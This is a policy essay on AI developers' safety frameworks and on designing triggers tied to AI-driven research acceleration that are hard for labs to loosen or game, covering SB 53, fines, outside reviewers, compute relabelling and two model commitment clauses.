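Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, rather than submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP therefore remained voluntary.

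Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" because it sorts risks into tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed the framework, because the company designed it to be easy to comply with. Anthropic is therefore legally bound only by its vague promises, not its detailed ones.

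Anthropic explained that the RSP describes what it thinks best practice should be, including where that exceeds or differs from the law. This is a sensible reason to keep two documents. A company trying a new kind of safety test may want to announce a target it could miss without breaking the law, and a state may want a stable text to enforce. But it doesn't explain why the binding document contains so little of what Anthropic was already doing. The company could have put its existing ASL-3 protections there and kept its more ambitious plans in the RSP.

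The split between Anthropic's RSP and its legal framework made little difference when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. If the RSP had been the legal framework, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, and Anthropic published both the same day. A legally binding RSP would have mattered more before the change. In May 2025, for instance, it would have made it risky for Anthropic to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4 while falling short of the security standard, though Anthropic could still have narrowed the standard first.

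### Does legal force make promises vaguer?

A lawyer advising a developer would probably recommend making vague promises. If a company promises 100 hours of expert testing before each release, an investigator can count the hours. But if the promise is only of "appropriate" testing, the Attorney General has to prove to a court with little experience of the subject that the testing was inappropriate. A company that makes the vaguer promise may face less legal risk for exactly the same tests.

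The record since SB 53 passed is short, but it fits this prediction. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has a separate document for California. OpenAI's omits the line on misalignment that caused the dispute over its Preparedness Framework. xAI, by contrast, copied its numerical limit on dishonesty into the framework it wrote for the law, but deleted the number six months after the law took effect.

The law can't explain all of this. In February 2025, Holden Karnofsky began pushing to replace the commitment to pause, and Anthropic loosened its security standard that May, when SB 53 was still a bill. xAI also left its limit in place for the first six months in which breaking it could have led to a fine. Even a thin binding document is better than none, because a large developer can no longer stop publishing a framework when it becomes inconvenient.

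The effect would be smaller if the law set minimum contents for frameworks. At present, a developer gains legal safety by removing a number from its framework and loses nothing. If every framework had to contain a number for each major risk, a developer could still pick a lenient one, but outsiders could compare it with other developers' numbers.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

In its amended prospectus, as Rijo reports, Anthropic gave its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16,956 million.

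$16,956 million ÷ 92 days ≈ $184 million a day

The maximum fine for one violation therefore equals about eight minutes of revenue. A year earlier, when quarterly revenue was $1,382 million, it equalled about an hour and a half. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts revenue growth in the latest quarter at 47 per cent. At that rate, a fixed fine shrinks by almost a third relative to revenue every three months.

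Despite this revenue, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. It is more useful to compare the fine with what a developer saves by breaking its own rule. Suppose a new model would add 10 per cent to Anthropic's revenue, and the framework requires two more weeks of testing. Waiting would cost the company about $258 million in sales. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, so it would take about 258 violations for the fines to match the lost sales. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a breach that lasts a month is one violation or thirty, but even thirty would bring at most $30 million in fines.

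The EU can impose much larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, or €15 million if that is more. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

A lawsuit could still hurt a Californian developer more than the fine, because the state's lawyers could demand internal documents and question staff under oath. Investors are another deterrent now that Anthropic's shares trade on the Nasdaq, because they can sue over misleading statements. The company could also lose customers as well as money if it were found to have broken its safety framework.

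Anthropic's legal form may also help. The company's *Form S-1* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. But members of the public can't sue to enforce that duty. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a further check, although Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

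### Who should write the standards

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, sees SB 53's lack of detailed requirements as a strength. In Gallagher's summary, Ball argues that AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, so technologists should lead. The history of the frameworks partly supports him. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's five autonomy tasks into law in 2023, developers would still have been running those tasks after their models had outgrown them.

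Gallagher accepts that politicians shouldn't write technical standards but doesn't think AI companies should either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules companies must follow, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it, so a company can't redefine profit in a year when it makes a loss. An equivalent body for AI could have decided whether Anthropic should measure acceleration against its average past pace or its fastest.

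AI evaluators lack the settled methods that accountants have, as Ajeya Cotra pointed out, so a standard written too early might force every developer to use the same flawed test. But a board could begin with procedural rules that don't depend on a mature science, such as how many test runs a developer must disclose or when it must announce a change. Ball's objection is weaker for such rules, because disclosing every run makes sense whichever test developers use.

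The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed licensed private regulators. The government would set the outcomes it wanted, for example a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Competing regulators would work out how to achieve them, and each developer would have to submit to one. This would let the rules change quickly without letting developers write them.

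Competition could also lower standards, since a developer choosing between two regulators has a reason to pick the more lenient one. The government would have to notice this and withdraw that regulator's licence. It could do so fairly easily if the harm being regulated were common, like car accidents, but a clean record provides almost no evidence about catastrophic risk. The government would therefore need to check the regulators' methods as well as their results, which would require much of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

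Private bodies that could verify compliance, such as the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), are only starting to form. Gallagher's warning about the compliance framework applies to them too, because even a careful auditor will find no violations of a standard that requires nothing.

### Washington's testing framework

In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress override state AI laws. It did not propose any federal duty to publish a framework or submit to outside checks. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict, so the plan could have left American developers with no binding framework.

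Three months later the administration took a more active role. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), published by the legal publication Lawfare, describes these events as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

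Losing its two best models for 19 days probably deters a developer far more than a $1 million fine. The government also makes its own judgement, so a developer can't avoid the consequence by interpreting its own test generously. But outsiders don't know what the government tests for or what result would lead it to block a model. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Officials under pressure from industry, or with a grudge against one company, could change a secret threshold with even less notice than a developer gives when it changes its own.

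### Amodei's plan

Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), contains the most detailed legislative proposal from the head of a leading developer. He calls the proposal "an early outline". He wants a law because he thinks self-regulation fails if even one company defects.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the proposals. Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, much earlier than under SB 53, which requires a report at release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test every frontier model. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the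 same access as its employees. Two further rules would limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the whole industry advances.

This plan would take from developers the final say on whether a model is safe enough, which no existing state law does. The plan is less specific about who would write the standards that testers apply.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, responded to Amodei's first essay in September by asking whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointing out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly answers the concern about self-policing, since officials could overrule Anthropic. It doesn't answer the concern about Anthropic's lead, because a limit on everyone's pace may also protect the company in front.

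The speed limit is the proposal closest to a safety trigger. Once a developer had trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities", it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and said it might lengthen it.

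In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait for each new model almost indescribably inadequate, and tests it by assuming six more generations of Claude. Each wait sets research back by less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model would double their pace, they lose only seven days.

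| Length of wait | Progress lost per generation | Over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 42 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 180 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 270 days |

A wait also gives people time to find out whether a model is safe before it helps build its successor, but two weeks is little time for that. METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, for example, would have fitted into a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one.

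Besides adopting the short wait, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. It said the delay had let it move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Its policy doesn't require it to reassign staff in this way at the AI R&D threshold.

The 14-day rule is still self-assessed. It applies to models that advance "the frontier of capabilities", and the waiting period starts after training. But developers often keep training a model in stages and can use an unfinished version for research. Anthropic decides whether a model advances the frontier and when its training has ended. An embedded evaluator would therefore need the training records and the logs of internal use to check that the company had waited.

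## Trigger designs that make drift harder

Anthropic decides when its 14-day wait begins and which models the wait covers. A better-designed trigger would leave the developer fewer such decisions. Suppose a laboratory promises: "When our acceleration factor reaches 2, we will raise the safety share of our AI research labour and computing power from 10 to 30 per cent." Its latest estimate of the factor is 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the same figures that METR published for Anthropic.

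In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants developers to commit beforehand to devoting a quarter of their computing power to safety once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and more as scores rise. Such a commitment is plausible, because Anthropic already measures and shifts the resources it gives to safety. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's estimate that safety work took about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power in one week of that month. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that by the end of November Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. But Anthropic chose when to take these steps, and it calls them experiments.

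### Fixing the test and the analysis in advance

The laboratory's promise doesn't specify how to calculate the factor, so the staff can choose among many methods after they have seen the data. Epoch AI, for example, compared seven kinds of trend when it looked for acceleration in AI capabilities. One was a single straight line, which assumes a constant pace, so a laboratory that picked it would get a factor of exactly 1 however fast its models improved.

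The choice of models matters too. By Mowshowitz's account, newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The laboratory can prevent this by registering its method with an outsider before each quarter begins. The registration would name the benchmarks, the baseline years, the type of trend and the rule for including models. This takes little effort, but the method will become outdated. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure, and if a laboratory had to keep using a saturated benchmark, its progress would appear to slow. The laboratory could run a replacement alongside the old test for two quarters and act on the higher result.

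Registration is less effective here than in medical research, where trials are registered before patients are recruited, because the laboratory already knows most of its data. Last year's scores are part of the trend, so the laboratory could try all seven trends privately and register the one that gives the lowest factor. The outsider should therefore choose the method, or at least see the results the other methods would have given. The laboratory could also finish a strong model in June and delay testing it until July, so the rule should count models from the day their training ended.

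### When does 1.9 count as 2?

A fixed method still produces an uncertain estimate, and the promise doesn't specify how to handle that uncertainty. On the plainest reading, the trigger fires when the central estimate reaches 2, so the laboratory changes nothing at 1.9.

Another rule would fire when the top of the interval reaches 2. At 2.8 it clearly has. A third rule would fire when the chance of a factor of 2 or more reaches some level, say 25 per cent. To apply it, the laboratory needs to turn the interval into a probability. A simple way is to assume a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. It suits ratios, because halving and doubling count as equally large changes. With a median of 1.9, the calculation is

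spread = ln(2.8 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159

distance to the threshold = ln(2 ÷ 1.9) ÷ 0.159 ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

A bell curve has about 37 per cent of its area beyond that point, so the rule fires.

| Rule | Value at the current estimate | Does it fire? | Central estimate at which it starts to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate reaches 2 | 1.9 | No | 2.00 |
| Chance of 2 or more reaches 25% | 37% | Yes | About 1.80 |
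| Top of the 95% interval reaches 2 | 2.8 | Yes | About 1.36 |

The last column assumes that the interval keeps the same proportions as the estimate changes.

The figure of 37 per cent depends less on the interval's level than on its skew. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) confirms that it is a 95 per cent interval, and a 90 per cent interval with the same ends would give 39 per cent. The interval extends 0.4 below the estimate and 0.9 above it. A lognormal curve is also skewed upwards, but one with this spread and a median of 1.9 would give an interval of only about 1.4 to 2.6. A lognormal curve that fits both published ends has a median of 2.05 and puts the chance at 56 per cent.

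Whether a rule with a 50 per cent threshold fires would depend on which curve the analyst drew, but one with a 25 per cent threshold would fire with either curve. METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in the models' scores, so 37 per cent is not a precise probability.

The right level depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a real doubling does three times as much harm as a false alarm, the laboratory should act once the chance passes 25 per cent, because

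0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1

The rule based on the top of the interval triggers action when there is about a 2.5 per cent chance that the threshold has been crossed, which makes sense only if a miss is 39 times as bad as a false alarm. That might be right for a trigger that directly prevents a catastrophe, but the rule seems too strict for one that moves a fifth of a laboratory's research.

Both cautious rules also give the laboratory a reason to measure carefully. If it could narrow its interval to between 1.8 and 2.0, the chance of a factor of 2 or more would fall to about 3 per cent, and it could legitimately carry on as before. Under the plain rule, it gains nothing from a narrower interval. But a laboratory can also make the interval look narrower by leaving out a source of error, so an outsider should calculate the interval as well as the estimate.

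### Early warnings and several signals

The 25 per cent rule already fires a little early, at about 1.80. A larger margin would give the laboratory time to prepare. The margin has to cover any progress that could happen before the next measurement, which was the purpose of the sixfold margin in Anthropic's first policy.

The acceleration factor may need a generous margin. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had put its speedup at 1.5 or more only six weeks before METR's report. Some of the rise to 1.9 came from better information rather than faster progress, but a laboratory that relied on published estimates would have had the same six weeks to prepare. ptd's proposal has a thinner margin than it seems. It would start at 205 points, while the forecast ptd uses puts AI able to outdo top human experts at 210. By ptd's reckoning, five points used to correspond to one doubling in the length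 of task a model can complete. ptd admits that a quarter of computing power at that stage looks like "a bad joke" beside stricter plans, but defends it as something developers might accept.

Early warnings go off when little is wrong, which makes them less credible. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low even though the models might have crossed the company's "early warning threshold". A developer can cite a finding like that as proof that the warning was too sensitive and raise the level, or it can keep the warning and ignore it. A specific duty that takes little effort to meet would make both harder. For example, when its estimate reached 1.5, the developer could have to name the people, projects and chips it would move at 2.

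Using several signals would protect against a developer that games a single measure. The laboratory could watch its acceleration factor, the share of research that AI does, and a reviewer's overall judgement, and act if any of them crossed its threshold. Anthropic could supply the second signal. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

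False alarms add up, however. If each of three independent signals has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm in a year, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

To keep the overall rate at 10 per cent, the laboratory would have to set each signal at about 3.5 per cent, which makes each one slower to fire when the danger is real.

A developer could also choose signals that will not be triggered. EconoTimes reported that METR found AI systems at Anthropic had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own. If every signal except the acceleration factor required AI to do this, a laboratory would in practice be relying on that factor alone.

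If a trigger requires several conditions to hold at once, each one gives the developer another way to avoid it. As Cotra explains, Anthropic's current rule on pace requires both a doubling and a plausible link to AI, and the company can dispute either. Weak evidence could still be useful if it could set off a trigger but not cancel one. A staff survey like the one METR criticised would do less harm if used this way, though staff who knew that a worrying result could set off the trigger might hesitate to give a worrying answer.

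### Who measures, and who gets the benefit of the doubt

All of these calculations can go wrong if the laboratory does them itself. Outside measurement stops the laboratory from choosing the most convenient run. It is also the only feature here that addresses the small, half-conscious choices through which German banks seem to have lowered their estimates.

The drawbacks of outside review are mostly the time it takes and the secrets it exposes. METR's team of two and a half people needed eleven weeks, so quarterly assessments would occupy the same team for most of the year. Repeating a registered calculation should be much quicker. The reviewer would also see training data that rivals would want. Anthropic has said it will give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and have them monitor measures like those it published. Amodei writes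 that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

A developer can evade outside measurement by controlling what the reviewer sees, as Anthropic could in the acceleration assessment. A developer could also, in principle, hire a more lenient reviewer next time. An independent body could prevent this second problem by appointing the reviewer and setting the fee.

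To address the first problem, the laboratory could agree to treat the threshold as crossed unless the reviewer confirms that it isn't. A refused request, a broken test or a late report would then count against the laboratory, giving it a strong reason to help the reviewer finish. Anthropic's second policy had a similar presumption, but the company's own executives decided whether they had rebutted it. At 1.9, the invented laboratory would have to convince an outsider that the chance of a doubling was under 25 per cent, when the obvious calculation gives 37 per cent.

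This gives the reviewer a lot of power, and reviewers will probably be biased towards caution. A reviewer may get the blame for a disaster if it wrongly clears a laboratory, but is unlikely to be blamed for an unnecessary shift of staff. A laboratory should be able to appeal to a second reviewer, provided that the response stays in force during the appeal so that the laboratory can't use appeals to delay it.

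### Notice before loosening

A developer that dislikes a result can still change the rule, but requiring advance notice removes the advantage of changing it at the last minute. Anthropic raised the bar for its AI R&D threshold on 8 July 2026. With 90 days' notice, the change would have taken effect on 6 October, and the company would have had to use its April definition, which was easier to meet, in its August Risk Report.

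Advance notice of a rule change doesn't by itself protect against a patient developer, which can announce a looser rule three months before it expects to need one. The protection lasts longer if models already in training stay under the old rule, because a frontier model takes months to build. A trigger based on the pace of progress isn't tied to any one model, so the old rule would instead cover any quarter that has already begun.

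A delay on loosening rules keeps a mistaken rule in force for longer, which is a real drawback if the mistake is expensive. But the laboratory could still tighten the rule overnight, so the delay never prevents it from responding to a new danger.

A developer can most easily avoid a notice period by keeping a rule's wording and reinterpreting it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. The notice period must therefore cover new interpretations too, and the stricter reading should apply until the period ends. A developer might also restart a training run under another name to bring it under the new rule. To prevent this, a run that starts from an older model's weights should keep that model's start date.

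### Graduated responses and a fixed date

A jump from 10 to 30 per cent at exactly 2 puts a fifth of the laboratory's research at stake over the last hundredth of the estimate. The laboratory could instead raise the share steadily as the factor climbs from 1.5 to 2:

safety share in per cent = 10 + 40 × (acceleration factor − 1.5)

This gives 26 per cent at 1.9 and 30 per cent at 2. Lowering an estimate from 2 to 1.9 would now save the laboratory 4 percentage points of its research rather than 20. A smaller penalty should also make it easier for staff to report an unwelcome number. Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old commitment to pause had made this too hard.

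Making requirements rise gradually with estimated risk does not guarantee accurate estimates. The German banks' capital requirements rose smoothly with their estimates of default risk, and those estimates were still too low. A gradual scale removes the special incentive to keep an estimate just below a threshold, but it creates a small incentive to underestimate at every level of risk.

Developers can also fail to define a new step before their models reach the highest existing one. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to specify protections for two levels beyond its current models and now specifies them only for the next one, because it considers more distant plans "overly rigid". The European Code of Practice, as METR quotes it, by contrast requires measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model has not reached. A laboratory that followed it would have to add a step above 2 before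 its model reached step 2.

That higher step might need a different kind of response, because moving labour guarantees effort but may not make anyone safer. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to block training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". A rule about results is closer to what people want from a trigger, but it requires someone to measure safety, which is harder than counting chips. It seems sensible to start with the labour rule and use some of the extra labour to work out how to measure results.

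A backstop takes effect on a set date, or after a set amount of computing power, whatever the measurements show. Much like the output floor for banks, it limits how much a developer can gain from a low estimate. The laboratory might agree to move to 30 per cent if its research computing power has grown fourfold since the last outside estimate. It could not then avoid the trigger by letting its tests lapse. Cotra argues that AI-driven acceleration could compound extremely rapidly. If so, even quarterly estimates might come too late, but a trigger based on a count of chips would not depend on them.

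Backstops are crude, and one tied to a date will sometimes fire when nothing dangerous has happened. A limit on computing power becomes looser over time, because better methods get more out of the same chips. Developers can also dispute when a waiting period begins, as they could with the one in Amodei's proposed law or Anthropic's own 14-day version.

### Relabelling capability work as safety work

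If a laboratory has 10 units of research computing power on safety and 90 on capabilities, and the trigger fires, it might have to show 30 on safety. The easiest way to do that is to relabel 20 units of capabilities work as safety work. Training a coding agent to make fewer mistakes becomes research on reliable agents, for instance. This isn't always dishonest, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer in some respects. But the laboratory would have met its commitment without moving any researcher or chip to a different task.

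Monitoring offers another route. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports the cost of watching OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour. If the invented laboratory added 20 units of monitoring to its 100 units of research and counted them as safety research, its safety share would be

(10 + 20) ÷ (100 + 20) = 25 per cent

It would be most of the way to 30 without running any new safety experiments. Monitoring may be well worth the money, but promising to fund it is different from promising to fund new experiments.

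The laboratory could also raise safety's share by enlarging the total. If it moved about 29 units from the chips that serve its customers to safety research, safety would have 39 of 129 units, or 30 per cent. Safety research would genuinely increase, but capability research would keep its 90 units and its pace.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, moving chips from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the risk starts lower. That is within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. If Gan is right, a laboratory can get most of the benefit by taking chips only from customers. But the result depends on how the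 model assumes safety research lowers risk, and taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. A trigger based on acceleration exists because the pace may itself be dangerous, so it makes sense to limit capability research as well.

Gan also finds that committing a fixed share to safety before anyone knows which safety methods will succeed has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Capability work relabeled as safety work does advance them, so the scheme depends on how safety work is defined.

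In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define capability work so that companies can't avoid limits on it by relabelling it. They note that the most robust option would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work. They then allow limited exceptions, such as narrow safety work, and would rather misclassify harmless work as capability work than the reverse. This makes the limits harder to evade but also restricts some good research. For example, training models to admit their own errors might not qualify for an exception, because customers also want such models.

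A definition can only be applied if there is a record to check against it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload, including its chip-hours, type of work, user, model and data. Below is an invented entry from such a log, with an added line for where the result goes.

| | Quarter before the trigger | Quarter after |
|---|---|---|
| Type of work | Coding skills (capability) | Reliable coding agents (safety) |
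| Team | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning |
| Data | Coding tasks, set 7 | Coding tasks, set 7, plus a few refusals |
| Computing power | 20 units | 20 units |
| Where the result goes | Next general model | Next general model |

Only the first line has really changed. An auditor with records for both quarters could also apply the new labels to the old quarter. If safety work then made up 30 per cent both before and after the trigger fired, any reported increase came from the relabelling.

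Dean and Larsen don't think a basic log would be reliable if a company tried to game it, since staff could enter false data or leave out some workloads. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent even then. If that means 6 percentage points of the total, the true figure for a laboratory that reported 30 per cent might be as low as 24, which is still far above 10.

The term "labour" needs its own definition. EconoTimes reported Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research used about 12 per cent of the company's research computing power in that July week. If "labour" meant only the chips that run AI researchers, moving 20 per cent of them would shift 2.4 per cent of all research computing power. The promise should therefore also cover experiments and training, and count human staff separately, by what they work on rather than by job title.

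### False alarms and room for judgement

Under the simple lognormal reading, an estimate of 1.9 leaves a 63 per cent chance that the true factor is below 2. The 25 per cent rule will so quite often fire too soon, and the consequences of those mistakes matter.

Cotra's model of research gives a rough estimate of the delay. The shift cuts both capability labour and experiments from 90 units to 70, or by 22 per cent, which slows improvements in methods by the same proportion. If the supply of chips for the final training runs keeps growing as before, the acceleration factor falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. After six months, the laboratory would be about a month behind where it would otherwise have been. Cutting the final training runs by the same proportion would add roughly two weeks to the delay.

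According to Parekh, Amodei observes that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing a month or so is serious. But it is far less than a laboratory would lose in a six-month pause. In return, the laboratory gets three times as much safety research, which stays useful even if the alarm was false.

The same calculation shows a flaw in the rule. Once the factor has fallen to 1.6, the chance of a doubling is only about 8 per cent. If the response ended whenever the chance dropped below 25 per cent, the laboratory would resume its earlier practices, the factor would return to 1.9 and the trigger would fire again. The reviewer therefore has to estimate what the factor would be without the response, which takes some judgement because it can't be measured directly.

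Judgement is useful elsewhere too. If the answers to several benchmarks leaked into a model's training data and its score jumped, a mechanical rule would move a fifth of the laboratory's research because of a data error. According to METR's survey, Microsoft's framework uses qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the science is young. A trigger that nobody could adjust would end up ignored or repealed. GovAI expects today's frameworks to become unfit for their purpose, and approves of Anthropic's continuing to revise its policy.

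The cases of drift came mostly from judgements that the developer made alone and in its own favour, so it matters who may use discretion and in which direction. In the passage Häggström quotes, Amodei would let a "qualified agency" lengthen the waiting period substantially, and mentions no power to shorten it. The invented laboratory could likewise tighten its rule whenever it liked but leave any exception to the reviewer. Exceptions should expire after a quarter, because temporary ones that nobody has to renew soon become permanent.

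### Two model clauses

The trigger could read as follows.

> Every quarter, a reviewer appointed by a body we do not control will estimate our acceleration factor, using a method that was registered before the quarter began and that counts our unreleased models. When the estimate reaches 1.5, we will give the reviewer a list of the people, projects and computing power that we would move if the trigger fired. The trigger fires unless the reviewer confirms, within 30 days of the quarter's end, that the chance of a factor of 2 or more is below 25 per cent. It also fires if AI does more than the registered share of our research, or if our research computing power grows fourfold without a new estimate. Within 30 days after the trigger fires, we will give safety work at least 30 per cent of our AI research labour and at least 30 per cent of our AI research computing power. We will also cut capability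 work's share of all our computing power, including what serves customers, by at least two-ninths. Work counts as capability work unless the reviewer agrees, from our workload log, that it is safety work. These measures end when the reviewer confirms that the chance of a factor of 2 or more would stay below 25 per cent without them.

The two-ninths reduction is the fall from 90 units to 70. It applies to the laboratory's whole stock of chips, so the laboratory couldn't satisfy it by borrowing from customers.

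The second clause covers amendments.

> We may tighten this rule at any time. At least 90 days before we loosen it or adopt a looser reading of it, we will publish the new text, our reasons and the latest estimate under both versions. The old version will still apply to any quarter that has begun, and any model already in training, when the change takes effect. If the latest estimated chance of a factor of 2 or more is above 10 per cent, we may loosen the rule only with the reviewer's published agreement. Where the wording is unclear, the stricter reading applies.
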